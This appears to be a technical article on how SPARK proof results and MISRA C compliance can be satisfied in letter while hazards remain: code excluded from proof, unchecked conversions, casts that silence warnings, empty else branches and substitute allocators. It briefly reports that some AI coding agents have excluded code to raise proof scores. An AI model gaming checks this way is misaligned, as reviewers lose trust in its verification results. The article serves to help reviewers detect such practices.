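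NVIDIA relies on rules for writing excluded code, followed by a mandatory review. Its *Unit Implementation* tells engineers to exclude individual subprograms instead of whole packages where they can, and to explain each exclusion in a comment. They must also switch Ada's run-time checks back on inside the excluded code. As written, the faulty sensor's value of 255 would pass these checks, because `Level` is an `Integer` and the rule does not enable postconditions. If `Level` had a type with the range 0 to 100, the assignment would fail a range check before the bad value reached the array.

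In NVIDIA's "Review Deactivated SPARK" review, reviewers look for every `Off` and for units without an explicit `On`, so they would find the unmarked code in AdaCore's example. They also search for `Skip_Proof`, an annotation that turns off proof for a piece of code while leaving it in SPARK. For each exclusion, they must be convinced that there was no straightforward way to avoid it, and they check the code against GNATprove's published assumptions one by one. Engineers also run a separate static analyser on the unproved Ada code, and running the unit tests evaluates most contracts.

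This review covers excluded Ada code. For code in C or other languages, NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* assigns many of the same assumptions to the people responsible for the software architecture. If the sensor wrapper called a C driver, the Ada reviewers could approve the wrapper even though its guarantee still depended on another team's work.

### Why "all checks proved" needs a count of exclusions

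GNATprove generates no run-time checks for a body it does not analyse, so excluding difficult code raises the percentage of checks proved. Suppose GNATprove proves 990 of a program's 1,000 checks. The ten failures are all in one subprogram, which contains 40 checks. If an engineer excludes that subprogram's body, the result rises from 99% to 100% of the remaining 960 checks, although the program is no safer and GNATprove has proved 30 fewer checks. A gate that required every check to pass would reject the first version and accept the second. This gives a coding agent a reason to exclude code, as some agents writing SPARK have done.

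Becker and colleagues published the share of code in SPARK beside the proof results for their glider.

| Part of the glider's software | Lines of code | Subprogram and package bodies in SPARK | Checks | Checks proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 6,750 | 81.9% | 3,214 | 88.1% |
| Hardware drivers | 32,903 | 15.5% | 765 | 92.5% |
| Run-time system | 15,769 | 8.6% | 2 | 100% |
| Whole system | 55,422 | 30.0% | 3,981 | 88.8% |

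The run-time system has the least code in SPARK of the three parts but the best proof score, 100% on just two checks. It also contained the wrong floating-point setting that caused the exception.

The low share for the drivers is partly due to generated descriptions of hardware addresses, which make up 43% of that code and contain no subprograms to prove. Some exclusions were also hard to avoid, because SPARK banned pointers at the time and the memory card driver used them in its interface. Much of the file system that called the driver therefore had to be outside SPARK as well.

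Reports on other projects can omit the share of code excluded from proof. Muen is a small open-source kernel that isolates programs and virtual machines running on the same computer. *Muen Separation Kernel* (Rueegsegger and Buerki, 2024) reports 765 checks, with none unproved. Flow analysis, which tracks how data moves through a program, settled 467 of them, automatic provers settled 291, and engineers justified the other seven. The summary has no column for excluded code, although a kernel has to execute processor instructions that SPARK cannot express.

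A 2013 report from the Muen project counted 2,463 lines of SPARK and 256 lines of assembly in the kernel, so about 9% was assembly. The share outside the proof was probably somewhat higher, because the kernel also had assembly instructions embedded in Ada code, and the counting tool classifies whole files by language. The seL4 kernel has a proof that extends down to its C code, but *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of ARM assembly that the proof assumes are correct.

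A reviewer would learn more from the number of proofs that rely on each trusted contract than from even a complete line count. The body of `Read_Level` contains one statement, but a hundred proved subprograms might use its result. A tool could count the dependent proofs from the implications that Kanig and colleagues proposed.

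## Unchecked conversions in Ada and casts in C

The reading of 255 reached the valve controller because GNATprove skipped the code that produced it. Bad values can also appear in code that a checker does examine, when the program moves data from one type to another. The program can convert the value, as when the integer 1 becomes the floating-point number 1.0, or it can keep the same bits and read them as a value of the new type.

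### Converting a value and reinterpreting its bits

In Ada, `Float (X)` converts the value of an integer `X` to floating point. Converting a floating-point number to an integer can fail, because the number may be too large for the integer type. Ada checks for this and raises an exception, which is how the loss of Ariane 501 began.

`Ada.Unchecked_Conversion` is a template. The engineer names a source type and a target type and gets a function that, according to a comment in GNU's *Ada.Unchecked_Conversion*, returns the source's bit pattern for the target type. When converting between 32-bit integer and floating-point types, the integer 1 becomes roughly 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and the floating-point number 1.0 becomes the integer 1,065,353,216. The function is the right tool when an integer holds the bits of a value of another type. For example, four bytes from a radio link might hold a temperature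 that another computer stored in floating-point form.

According to GCC's *RM 13.9(14-17): Unchecked Conversion*, the GNAT compiler places no restrictions on unchecked conversions and warns only if the two types differ in size. GNAT also follows the Ada standard's advice not to add unnecessary run-time checks that the bits represent a valid value of the new type.

### What GNATprove checks

GNATprove is stricter than the compiler. It checks that the two types have the same size, that the source type has no unused bits, and that every possible bit pattern is a valid value of the target type.

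According to AdaCore's *Representation Issues*, a target type that occupies N bits must have exactly 2ᴺ valid values. An unsigned eight-bit integer has 256, so it qualifies. A percentage type with the range 0 to 100, stored in eight bits, has only 101. The other 155 bit patterns, including the disconnected sensor's 255, are invalid, so GNATprove reports the type as an unsuitable target.

GNATprove checks for unused bits because it treats the conversion as a mathematical function, which must return the same result for equal inputs. AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* gives the example of a record that stores a single Boolean in one bit of a byte. Two such records can be equal in Ada but differ in the other seven bits, so they could convert to different characters.

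The same guide has an example that passes the size check and fails on validity:

`function Int_To_Float is new Ada.Unchecked_Conversion (Integer, Float);`

GNATprove reports that `Float` is unsuitable as a target because some bit patterns are not valid floating-point numbers. One of them is hexadecimal 7FC00000. As an integer, it is 2,143,289,344, an ordinary value. In floating-point format, its eight exponent bits and the top bit of its fraction are all 1. Microchip's *Zero, Infinity, Not a Number (NaN) and Subnormal Values* identifies that combination as a quiet NaN ("not a number"). Processors produce NaNs for operations with no sensible answer, such as zero divided by zero.

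A program could easily receive this pattern. Source code published by openSUSE for QEMU, a processor emulator, uses 7FC00000 as the default single-precision NaN on ARM and PowerPC. A sensor whose computer divides zero by zero and transmits the result may well send these bits. About one in 256 of all 32-bit patterns is a NaN.

If the program uses the converted number as a temperature and shuts a heater down when `Temp > 90.0`, a NaN prevents the shutdown because any such comparison with a NaN is false. GNATprove can still prove that either `Temp > 90.0` or `Temp <= 90.0` must be true, which holds for every number but not for a NaN. Under the Ada Rapporteur Group's *Annotated Ada Reference Manual (Ada 202y Draft 1)*, a program may copy an invalid result or test whether it is valid, but using it directly in a calculation makes execution "erroneous", meaning that Ada no longer defines what the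 program does.

Older versions of SPARK lacked these checks. An older edition of AdaCore's *Representation Issues* made users entirely responsible for ensuring that unchecked conversions were valid. A clean report from an old version of GNATprove is therefore not evidence that the code's conversions are safe.

### Why testing the result does not help the proof

Ada has an attribute for detecting invalid data. `Y'Valid` is true if the bits in `Y` form a valid value of its type, and the Ada Rapporteur Group recommends it for checking the result of an unchecked conversion. An engineer who sees GNATprove's message might reasonably write this:

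```
Y := Int_To_Float (X);
if Y'Valid then
   Use_Reading (Y);
else
   Report_Fault;
end if;
```

When the program runs, the test catches 7FC00000 and the program reports a fault. But GNATprove assumes that `Y'Valid` is true. In AdaCore's example, the line after the conversion asserts `Y'Valid`, and GNATprove reports the assertion as proved. In the same output, it reports that the conversion could produce an invalid value and warns that it has assumed the attribute to be true.

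AdaCore reasons that SPARK code cannot create an invalid value, because GNATprove checks every construct that might. This holds as long as those checks succeed. Here the check on the conversion has failed, so the assumption that `Valid` returns True is no longer justified, but GNATprove still makes it.

The message about the conversion also stays, whatever tests come before or after a call, because it concerns the types and GNATprove attaches it to the line that creates `Int_To_Float`. GNATprove now treats the `else` branch as unreachable, so it can prove any check there, as it can under contradictory assumptions. The proof of the code that handles a faulty sensor is therefore vacuous.

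Recent versions of GNATprove let an engineer mark a variable, or the result of an unchecked conversion, as `Potentially_Invalid`. GNATprove then accepts a target type with invalid patterns, but generally requires a proof that the value is valid wherever the program reads it. It also stops assuming that `Valid` is true for the marked data, so the test above would count towards the proof. AdaCore's release 25.1 did not yet have this option. An engineer cannot mark a parameter that holds a single number, such as `Y` if it is an output of the procedure, and so has to test the value in a marked local variable before copying it out. AdaCore advises using the mark only where necessary, because it creates more checks to prove.

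A team can also turn GNATprove's warning about the misleading `Valid` test into an error by running the tool with `-D attribute-valid-always-true`. AdaCore explains that a `pragma Warnings` in the source cannot suppress a warning promoted on the command line. This is useful in a check that AI-written code must pass, because a coding agent that can edit only the source files could not switch the error off.

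### Where the hazard returns

An engineer can justify the message about `Int_To_Float` with `pragma Annotate`. Because GNATprove reports the message on the line that creates the function, one justification covers every call. A reviewer may have accepted the justification because the only caller rejected bad bit patterns before calling the function. If someone later adds a second caller without that test, GNATprove will not repeat the message. NVIDIA's process avoids this example by banning floating-point numbers.

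Moving the conversion into excluded code removes the message without a justification, and the mistake may also go undetected at run time. GNAT has optional validity checks, but GCC's *Validity Checking* lists only case statements and array indices on the left of an assignment as checked by default. The switch `-gnatp` suppresses all run-time checks, including these.

A program can also reinterpret bits without calling any conversion function, by placing one variable on top of another:

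`Y : Float with Address => X'Address;`

`X` and `Y` are now two names for the same memory, which is called an overlay. If the program can change both variables, GNATprove treats the overlay as an unchecked conversion in each direction and applies the same checks on size and validity. An overlay of `Float` on `Integer` therefore fails, just as `Int_To_Float` did. Even when an overlay passes, the compiler may assume that variables of different types never share memory, and so keep using an old copy of one after the program has changed the other. AdaCore warns that GNATprove's checks do not rule this out.

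GNATprove gives much weaker results when the address is a number, as it is for a hardware register. Suppose an engineer declares the tank sensor's register as a percentage from 0 to 100 and gives its address in memory. GNATprove assumes that any value read from it is in range. It prints a warning about an "imprecisely supported address specification" but generates no check that could fail. The disconnected sensor's 255 still gets through, even though the engineer has not excluded any code, converted anything or written an assumption. A gate that counts only unproved checks would accept the program. NVIDIA requires a reviewer to examine every suppressed warning of this kind.

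Conversions from integers to pointers work in a similar way. AdaCore's example turns the number 30 into a pointer to an integer. GNATprove accepts the conversion and warns that it has assumed the pointer is valid, points to a valid integer, and has no aliases. On most machines there is no reason to expect an integer at address 30. GNATprove rejects the opposite conversion, from a pointer to an integer, because SPARK does not handle addresses.

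### Casts in C that silence a warning

A C cast between number types converts the value, but it can lose part of it without any error. Suppose an oven's controller measures 300 °C in a 16-bit variable and copies it into an eight-bit one:

```
uint16_t reading = 300;
uint8_t  level   = reading;
```

This breaks Rule 10.3. In the list of rule headings in SciTools' *MISRA C 2025*, that rule forbids assigning a value to a variable with a narrower "essential type" or one of a different category. Essential types are MISRA's own classification of C's types, which it uses because C often changes the type of a value silently in the middle of an expression. The quickest way to remove the message is to add a cast:

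`uint8_t level = (uint8_t)reading;`

The assignment now complies because both sides are eight bits wide. But an eight-bit unsigned variable holds at most 255, so C subtracts 256 from 300 and stores 44. The controller treats a 300 °C oven as if it were at 44 °C and keeps heating it. C defines this result, so a tool that looks for undefined behaviour does not report it. Rule 10.5, which is advisory, discourages casts to an "inappropriate" type, but it covers changes of category, such as from a number to a Boolean.

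MISRA could hardly ban the cast outright, because an engineer who splits a 16-bit number into two bytes for transmission writes the same cast and wants to lose the upper half. The guideline that applies to the oven is Directive 4.1, on minimising run-time failures, but no tool can check compliance with it. MISRA (2025) also relies on this directive for integer overflow. It compares the 2025 guidelines with a public catalogue of software weaknesses and rates their coverage of integer overflow as "weak", because no rule addresses it directly.

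MISRA does have rules against a cast that comes too late. Take two 16-bit unsigned variables, `a` and `b`, each holding 300:

`uint32_t area = (uint32_t)(a * b);`

The correct product is 90,000. On a processor whose basic integer has 16 bits, C multiplies in 16 bits and gets 24,464, which is 90,000 minus 65,536. The cast then puts this wrong number into a 32-bit variable. On a processor with 32-bit integers, the same line gives 90,000, so tests on a desktop computer would pass.

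Rule 10.8 forbids this cast because it converts a composite expression, one that combines values with an operator such as `*` or `+`, to a wider type. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 10.8* uses a 16-bit addition to show that the result may vary between implementations. The 2025 edition of MISRA C keeps the rule's number and wording. Rule 10.6 covers the same mistake without a cast. PVS-Studio's *V2596. MISRA. The value of a composite expression should not be assigned* (2025) gives the example of adding 30,000 and 40,000 in 16-bit variables and assigning the sum to a 32-bit one. In 16-bit arithmetic, that sum is 4,464. An engineer who responds to the Rule 10.6 message by casting the sum will get a Rule 10.8 message instead.

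The proper repair is to widen one operand before multiplying, with `(uint32_t)a * b`. But there is also a rewrite that satisfies Rules 10.6 and 10.8 and keeps the error:

```
uint16_t product = a * b;
uint32_t area    = product;
```

The first line assigns a 16-bit expression to a 16-bit variable. The second widens a plain variable, so Rules 10.6 and 10.8, which cover only composite expressions, do not apply. The result is now 24,464 on every processor, including those on which the original line was correct.

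### Reinterpreting memory in C

C has no single equivalent of `Ada.Unchecked_Conversion`, but several techniques have the same effect. The table shows how the 2025 edition treats four ways of reading an integer's bits as a floating-point number.

| Technique | Rule | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Cast the integer's address to a floating-point pointer and read through it | 11.3: no conversion between pointers to different object types | Required |
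| Store the address in a `void` pointer, which has no particular type, then convert that to a floating-point pointer | 11.5: no conversion from a `void` pointer to an object pointer | Advisory |
| Write the integer into a union, whose members share the same memory, and read the floating-point member | 19.2: no use of `union` | Advisory |
| | 19.3: no reading of a member that the program has not set | Required |
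| Copy the bytes with the library function `memcpy` | 21.15: both pointers must be to compatible types | Required |

Converting the pointer through `void *` avoids violating Rule 11.3, which is required, and breaks only an advisory rule about pointers. The program still has undefined behaviour when it reads the integer as a floating-point number, which the required Rule 1.3 forbids. But to find that violation, a tool now has to follow the pointer through the program instead of checking one cast.

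Copying the bytes is the technique that C supports best, because it creates no pointer of the wrong type, but MISRA still requires a deviation for it. Rule numbers can mislead a reviewer who checks such deviations. SciTools' 2025 list has no Rule 11.7, so a deviation that cites that rule was written for an earlier edition.

These rules restrict the conversion technique but don't address the resulting value. Once a project has approved a deviation for `memcpy`, 7FC00000 becomes a NaN, and no pointer or union rule applies to what happens next. None of the rules is equivalent to GNATprove's test of whether every bit pattern is valid. Whoever approves the deviation would have to ask for a check on the data as well.

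### Checking the value before converting it

For the oven, a real repair tests the reading while it is still in the wider type:

```
if (reading <= 255U) {
    level = (uint8_t)reading;
    fault = false;
} else {
    level = 255U;
    fault = true;
}
```

The cast is unchanged, but it can no longer lose part of the value. The `fault` variable matters because only setting `level` to 255 would hide the problem, as forcing values into range did in the glider software.

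In SPARK, the tank sensor's register should have a type with the full range of 0 to 255, as AdaCore recommends for any data from outside the program. The engineer then compares the reading with 100 and, if it is no greater, uses an ordinary conversion to the percentage type. GNATprove can use the comparison to prove the conversion safe, so the code needs no unchecked conversion or justification. If someone later deletes the comparison, GNATprove reports a possible range error.

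The floating-point temperature is harder because it requires an unchecked conversion. The program can inspect the integer first and reject any pattern whose eight exponent bits are all 1, which excludes infinities as well as NaNs. GNATprove will still issue a message about the types unless the engineer uses `Potentially_Invalid`. A team that has an older version and must justify the message can declare `Int_To_Float` inside the one function that performs the test, so that other code cannot bypass the test.

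All three repairs require deciding what the system does with a bad reading. The oven should probably switch its heater off. For the tank, closing the valve might be safe in one plant and cause a flood in another. A SPARK engineer can make a good reading a precondition of the procedure that moves the valve, and GNATprove will then report any call that might violate it. But a caller could satisfy that precondition by doing nothing when the sensor fails, which leaves the valve where it was.

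## Rewrites and deviations that satisfy MISRA C but keep the hazard

Code that does nothing when a sensor fails can also satisfy MISRA C. Some guidelines require a construct, such as a final `else`, which an engineer can add without handling the fault. Others ban a construct, which an engineer can replace with one that has the same weakness. Unlike a deviation, a rewrite usually leaves no written record.

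### An error status cast to void

C functions often report failure through their return value, and C lets the caller ignore it. Rule 17.7 requires the program to use the value that a function returns, so that nobody loses an error status by accident. Suppose the tank controller is now in C and reads the level like this:

```
static uint8_t level;

(void)read_level(&level);
set_valve(level);
```

If a reading fails, `read_level` returns an error status and leaves `level` unchanged. Without the `(void)` cast, a tool would report a violation of Rule 17.7. The cast discards the status explicitly, and MathWorks marks such a call as compliant in the documentation for its Rule 17.7 checker. If the sensor's cable breaks when the tank is 40% full, the controller keeps setting the valve for 40% however full the tank gets. Rule 9.1, the mandatory rule about unset variables, doesn't help, because `level`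 still holds the old value.

Directive 4.7 should catch this, because it requires the program to test any error information that a function returns, but tools enforce it unevenly. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 D4.7* describes a checker with only partial support, which looks at calls to certain standard functions and so would not check a project's own `read_level`. Even for those standard functions, it accepts a cast to void unless the function is critical. For example, it lets a program discard the status of `pthread_attr_init`, which prepares the settings for a new thread, but not that of `pthread_create`, which starts one.

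The compiler maker IAR has several checks for the same directive. *MISRAC2012-Dir-4.7_a* passes a program that stores the result of a call and never reads it. *MISRAC2012-Dir-4.7_c* reports a stored result that the program doesn't test, and it is the only one of the two that is on by default.

The cast has honest uses. Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, a set of ten coding rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, accepts it where the program would do the same thing whether or not the call succeeded, as with most calls that print text. In more doubtful cases Holzmann wants a comment explaining why the value doesn't matter. For the tank it clearly does matter, and the repair is to test it:

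```
if (read_level(&level) == READ_OK) {
    set_valve(level);
} else {
    enter_fault_state();
}
```

A real controller might tolerate two or three failed readings in a row before entering the fault state, since one failure may be electrical noise.

### A final else that handles nothing

Rule 15.7 is the counterpart of the rule that every switch statement needs a default. It requires every chain of `if` and `else if` to end with an `else`, for values that none of the conditions covers. Suppose a pump fills the tank:

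```
if (level < 90U) {
    pump = ON;
} else if (level <= 100U) {
    pump = OFF;
} else {
    /* no action */
}
```

The last branch removes the tool's message. When the sensor comes loose and gives 255, neither condition is true, so the pump stays as it was. If it was on, it keeps running until the tank overflows.

Rule 9.1 might happen to catch this. If `pump` is a local variable without an initial value, the empty branch leaves it unset, and reading it afterwards breaks this mandatory rule. But the rule doesn't apply to a `static` variable, which keeps its value between calls, and an engineer can satisfy it for a local variable by writing `pump = ON` at the top of the function. Directive 4.14, which requires a validity check on values from outside the program, is a better basis for an objection, but the code does compare the level with 100, even though it does nothing with the result.

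Adding `pump = OFF;` and `fault = true;` to the last branch repairs the code. An empty `else`, like an empty default, is sometimes correct, for example in code that should ignore unrecognised keys on a keypad.

### A home-made pool instead of malloc

Rule 21.3 bans `malloc`, the C library function that gives a program a block of memory on request, and `free`, which gives the block back. Bagnara and colleagues explain that the library versions have unknown timing and may split free memory into pieces too small to use. Any allocator that works this way can also run out of memory or leave the program with a dangling pointer, which refers to a block the program has already given back.

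An engineer can remove the Rule 21.3 message by writing a small allocator:

```
static message_t pool[16];
static bool      in_use[16];
```

One function finds a free block, marks it as in use and returns a pointer to it. Another marks the block as free again. This is an improvement in some ways, because blocks of equal size cannot fragment and searching 16 entries takes a short, predictable time.

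Dangling pointers are still possible. Suppose the alarm routine keeps a pointer to block 3 after another routine has released the block. The next routine to request a block gets block 3 and stores a valve command there. When the alarm routine writes through its old pointer, it changes the valve command.

The rewrite also makes this mistake harder for tools to find. With `malloc`, using a block after freeing it is undefined behaviour, which Rule 1.3 forbids and many tools check for. The pool's blocks are elements of an array that exists for the whole run, so writing to one through an old pointer is legal C. Rule 22.1 requires a program to release the resources it obtains, but it covers only those from the standard library, so it no longer applies.

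Directive 4.12 does forbid the pool, because it bans dynamic memory allocation, and Bagnara and colleagues say that it covers the technique "however it is implemented". A tool can search for the name `malloc`, but it has no equally simple way to recognise that two functions and an array form an allocator, so a reviewer probably has to spot the pool.

The simplest repair is to give each message its own permanent storage. Holzmann's third rule allows allocation only during startup, which also prevents reuse. If the system must reuse blocks, it can replace pointers with handles. A handle holds a block number and a copy of that block's counter, which the pool increments each time it releases the block. An old handle then has the wrong count, so the access function rejects it. The counter needs to be large, because an eight-bit one returns to the same value after 256 releases. This design still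 needs a deviation from Directive 4.12.

### Recursion replaced by a loop with a fixed stack

Rule 17.2 forbids functions that call themselves, because recursion makes it hard to work out how much stack a program will need. The stack is the memory that holds functions' local variables, and each call uses some of it. If the stack overflows, the program may overwrite other data.

Suppose a function reads messages containing nested brackets and calls itself at each opening bracket. To comply, an engineer replaces the calls with a loop and an array:

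```
static position_t saved[32];
static uint32_t   depth = 0U;

saved[depth] = current;
depth++;
```

The last two lines run at each opening bracket, and a closing bracket reduces `depth` by one. The first 32 nested brackets fill entries 0 to 31. The 33rd writes to `saved[32]`, past the end of the array.

This version can be worse than the original. If the processor had 4,096 bytes of stack to spare and each recursive call used 40 bytes, the original could handle about 100 levels. The compliant code fails at 33, and anyone who can send the device a message can make it fail.

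MISRA C does forbid the overflow. In C, `saved[depth]` is pointer arithmetic, and Rule 18.1 requires the result to stay inside the array. Rule 1.3 forbids the undefined behaviour that occurs when it doesn't. But whether `depth` reaches 32 depends on messages that arrive while the program runs, so a tool may be unable to decide whether the code complies. The engineer has replaced a function that calls itself by name, which every competent tool will find, with a possible overflow that is hard to detect.

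The fix is to test `depth < 32U` before saving and reject the message if the test fails. Similarly, Holzmann's second rule requires that a loop exceeding its limit trigger an assertion failure and that the function return an error. The caller then has to test that error, because discarding it with a cast to void would bring back the hazard.

### Which rules are easiest to obey in letter only

Bagnara and colleagues sort the 175 guidelines in the edition they describe into 16 sets, according to why each guideline exists. The sets are meant to help engineers choose between complying and deviating, and each comes with a question to ask. For guidelines against losing information while the program runs, the question is "Am I losing valuable information here?", and the answer for `(void)read_level(&level)` is yes.

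The sets also help predict where code is likely to comply with the wording but keep the hazard. The table pairs each of six sets with an easy way to satisfy its wording.

| Why the guideline exists | Number of guidelines | Example | How code can obey only the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the language, compiler or library | 41 | Do not read unset variables | Set the variable to an arbitrary value |
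| Features that are hard to use correctly | 28 | No `malloc`, no recursion | Build a substitute |
| Loss of information that the compiler needs | 14 | Limits on pointer conversions | Convert through a `void` pointer |
| Misuse of types | 12 | Do not assign to a narrower type | Add a cast |
| Loss of information at run time | 6 | End `else if` chains with `else` | Leave the branch empty |
| Untrusted input | 1 | Check values from outside | Check, then ignore the result |

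All four rewrites come from two sets of guidelines, hard-to-use features and run-time information loss, which together contain 34 guidelines. Rules in the first set mostly ban constructs by name, although the danger comes from what the constructs do. Rules in the second often require a construct whose usefulness depends on what the engineer puts in it. In both cases, a tool can easily check the form of the code but can barely check its effect.

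The largest set of rules is harder to satisfy without removing the hazard, because many of its rules describe the failure itself. For example, code that complies with Rule 18.1 can't write past the end of an array. But tools often can't decide whether code complies with such rules, and some can still be satisfied while the hazard remains. Setting a tank level to zero at the start of a function satisfies Rule 9.1, but the program may then treat a full tank as empty.

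### An assertion rule that refuses credit for empty assertions

Holzmann's fifth rule guards against this kind of compliance. It requires an average of at least two assertions per function, to catch conditions that should never occur. Programmers could pad their code to reach that number, so any assertion that a checking tool can prove will never fail violates the rule. *The Power of Ten*, another version of the same rules, states that adding `assert(true)` does not satisfy the requirement.

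If `level` is an eight-bit unsigned number, `assert(level <= 255U)` can never fail, because no such number exceeds 255. A tool can prove this and reject the assertion, even though it looks like a check on the sensor. `assert(level <= 100U)` counts, because a disconnected sensor would make it fail. The rule also requires a recovery action, such as returning an error, when an assertion fails.

SPARK engineers add assertions hoping that GNATprove will prove them. Holzmann's assertions, by contrast, need to be able to fail, because they are there to catch mistakes that nobody has ruled out.

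The rule still allows some padding. A weak tool will miss some assertions that can never fail, and because the requirement is an average, a project could put ten assertions in one function and none in the next four. The same idea would still work for some MISRA rules. A team could set its tool to report any final `else` that contains no statements, and ask a person to approve the ones that are right.

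### Deviations, permits and re-categorisation

The four rules that prompted these rewrites are all required rather than mandatory, so in each case the team could have kept the original code and asked for a deviation. MISRA C does not allow deviations from mandatory guidelines. SciTools' list of the 2025 guidelines has 22 of these, including Rule 9.1 and Rule 22.2, which forbids freeing memory that did not come from the standard library.

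MISRA says that a deviation record should identify the guideline, the circumstances in which breaking it is acceptable, the reason, the technical background, and any precautions. Reviewers must be able to find every place in the code where the deviation applies, and a designated technical authority must consent to it. MISRA accepts a deviation if it improves overall code quality, allows access to hardware, resolves conflicts that appear when a project integrates code from elsewhere, or covers outside code that never followed the guidelines. It does not accept a deviation made for a developer's convenience, or one that a reasonable alternative would avoid. A deviation for the ignored sensor status would be unacceptable for both reasons.

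Many deviations follow the same pattern, so MISRA allows permits. A permit describes a situation in which a violation may be justified and sets conditions for it. Each use still needs its own record. MISRA publishes some permits, and customers and suppliers can write others, but no project has to accept a violation just because a published permit covers it.

The customer and supplier also agree a re-categorisation plan at the start, which can make required guidelines mandatory. MISRA recommends this to limit violations, because engineers rarely have a compelling reason to break most required guidelines. But mandatory guidelines allow no deviations, so an engineer whose code breaks one has to rewrite it, and the quickest rewrite may be a poor one. MISRA does not discuss this drawback.

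MISRA's example of a deviation concerns Rule 10.6, which restricts assigning the result of a calculation to a wider type. An engine controller multiplies two 16-bit numbers to get a 32-bit result. With the casts that the rule requires, the compiler inserts a call to a routine that takes up to 100 processor cycles, although the processor can do the multiplication in one. Because of the delay, the vehicle could miss its emissions target, which could cost more than $10 million. The deviation record includes the team's reasons for rejecting a faster clock, a different processor, another compiler and a rewritten library routine.

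The permit for this record allows exactly one multiplication of two 16-bit values, and only if the processor's basic integer is 32 bits wide. If someone moves the code to a processor with 16-bit integers, where the product could overflow as 300 times 300 did, a reviewer can see from the permit that the deviation is no longer valid.

Deviation records can also contain mistakes. MISRA's example record is numbered D_00102, but the comment in its sample code refers to R_00102, so an engineer searching the code for the record's number would miss the comment.

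### An honest deviation and a silent rewrite

MISRA warns that without a disciplined process "it is easy for that freedom to be abused". It says abuse at best makes claims of compliance less credible and at worst harms code quality, safety or security.

An abused deviation is at least visible. For example, MathWorks' *Deviations Rationale for MISRA C:2012 Compliance* records a deviation from Directive 4.7. The code that the company's generator produces for AUTOSAR, a standard architecture for car electronics, doesn't test whether sending a value succeeded. MathWorks argues that the receiving program typically handles such failures, because the returned status does not always cover every possible error. It also states that, as a result, the sending program cannot react to a failure.

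A cast to void would make the program behave identically, but it would give reviewers no argument to check. A reviewer who reads the record can ask whether the receiver in this car detects a missing message.

MISRA's compliance reporting nevertheless makes the rewrite look better than a deviation. At the end of a project, the supplier summarises its compliance with each guideline. It enters "Deviations" for a required guideline with an approved deviation and "Compliant" for one with no violations. The team that threw away the sensor status can therefore report a better result for Rule 17.7 than a team that documented the same choice, and a customer who counts deviations would prefer the supplier that disclosed less.

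MISRA's advice on handling tool messages leaves another gap. When a tool reports a possible violation or a false one, MISRA says that changing the code to remove the message is sometimes the easiest and quickest solution. If the team leaves the code alone, MISRA asks for a record of the investigation. A team could close the gap by comparing the tool's messages before and after each change and reviewing every edit that removed one.

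### Faults introduced by compliance edits

Even an honest rewrite can add a fault. Hatton (2005), in *Language subsetting in an industrial context*, argued that full compliance might therefore leave a program with more faults than it had before. Suppose a checker reports *f* genuine faults and *g* harmless violations in every 1,000 lines. Engineers edit the code for all of them, and each edit has a probability *p* of adding a new fault. Compliance makes the program worse if

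p(f + g) > f

Hatton took *p* to be about 0.15, from Adams's 1984 study of software corrections, and *f* to be about 8. To estimate *g*, Hatton ran two checking tools on seven commercial packages totalling about 135,000 lines, including an engine management system and a television set-top box. The 2004 edition of MISRA C gave about one genuine fault for every 35 harmless violations, compared with one for every 50 under the 1998 edition. At the 2004 ratio, engineers would make 288 edits per 1,000 lines to remove 8 faults, and would introduce about 43 new ones.

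The result depends heavily on *p*. Adams studied corrections of faults, whereas many MISRA edits are trivial, such as putting braces around a single statement. If the 280 harmless edits each had a 1% chance of adding a fault and the 8 genuine corrections kept the 15% chance, compliance would halve the number of faults to about 4. Replacing recursion with a loop is much riskier than adding braces, so a single rate does not describe all edits well. Hatton recommended using the standard only with careful, selective deviations. According to the software company Qt, the 2025 edition of MISRA C no longer expects a function to have a single exit, which was one of the eight rules that Hatton found noisiest.

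In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), Boogerd and Moonen tested whether violations of MISRA C 2004 point to real faults. They studied about 91,000 lines of C in the driver for an NXP device that receives television on a phone. They ran a MISRA checker on 214 versions of the software and followed each violation to see whether developers later changed its line to fix a fault. The developers had not used a coding standard, so they had not already removed the violations.

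Developers changed 17% of all lines for that reason, so a rule that marked lines at random would score about 17%. Of the 72 rules with any violations, nine did significantly better than chance and 29 scored zero. Sixty-one rules scored below Adams's 15%, which suggests that fixing their violations could have added more faults than it removed.

A second study, *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009), covered about 40 releases of a larger NXP television component. This time it measured how often newly written lines in the project contained faults. Only 10 of 88 rules scored significantly above that rate, and half scored zero. Only one rule, on function declarations, did well in both projects, so a team can't simply copy another team's list of useful rules.

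Their data include the 2004 versions of the requirements behind the four rewrites.

| Requirement | Violations in the driver | Later changed to fix a fault | Violations in the TV component | Later changed to fix a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test returned error information | About 1,000 | 3% | About 14,000 | 0.6% |
| End `else if` chains with `else` | 55 | 5% | 125 | 5% |
| No dynamic memory allocation | 44 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
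| No recursion | None | – | 18 | 0% |

An engineer told to clear 14,000 untested return values, nearly all of them apparently harmless, has an obvious reason to add a cast to each one, and the few that do need testing would then look the same as the rest.

These figures probably understate the value of the rules. Boogerd and Moonen could not match a violation to a fault if developers fixed the fault only by adding new lines, such as a forgotten check. Neither study observed engineers editing code to comply, so the idea that compliance adds faults still rests on rates measured for other kinds of change. Observing a television receiver for less than a year is also unlikely to reveal rare failures. A sensor cable might break once in ten years, and the missing test for a broken cable would look harmless until then.

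## How human engineers have set checks aside

A missing check can look harmless for years until conditions expose it. When engineers built the Ariane 5 rocket, they left out a protection that the previous rocket, Ariane 4, had never needed. Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, exposed the omission less than a minute after lift-off. Ten years later, a maintainer of Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, removed a line of code to stop a tool's warnings. For almost two years afterwards, Debian systems generated encryption keys that an attacker could guess. Neither the Ariane engineers nor the Debian maintainer was trying to fool a checker.

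### Ariane 501: three variables left unprotected

Ariane 501 carried two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement. About 30 seconds after lift-off on 4 June 1996, the back-up unit shut down, and the active one followed roughly a twentieth of a second later. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Inquiry Board's report, traced both shutdowns to the same conversion in the units' Ada code, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer.

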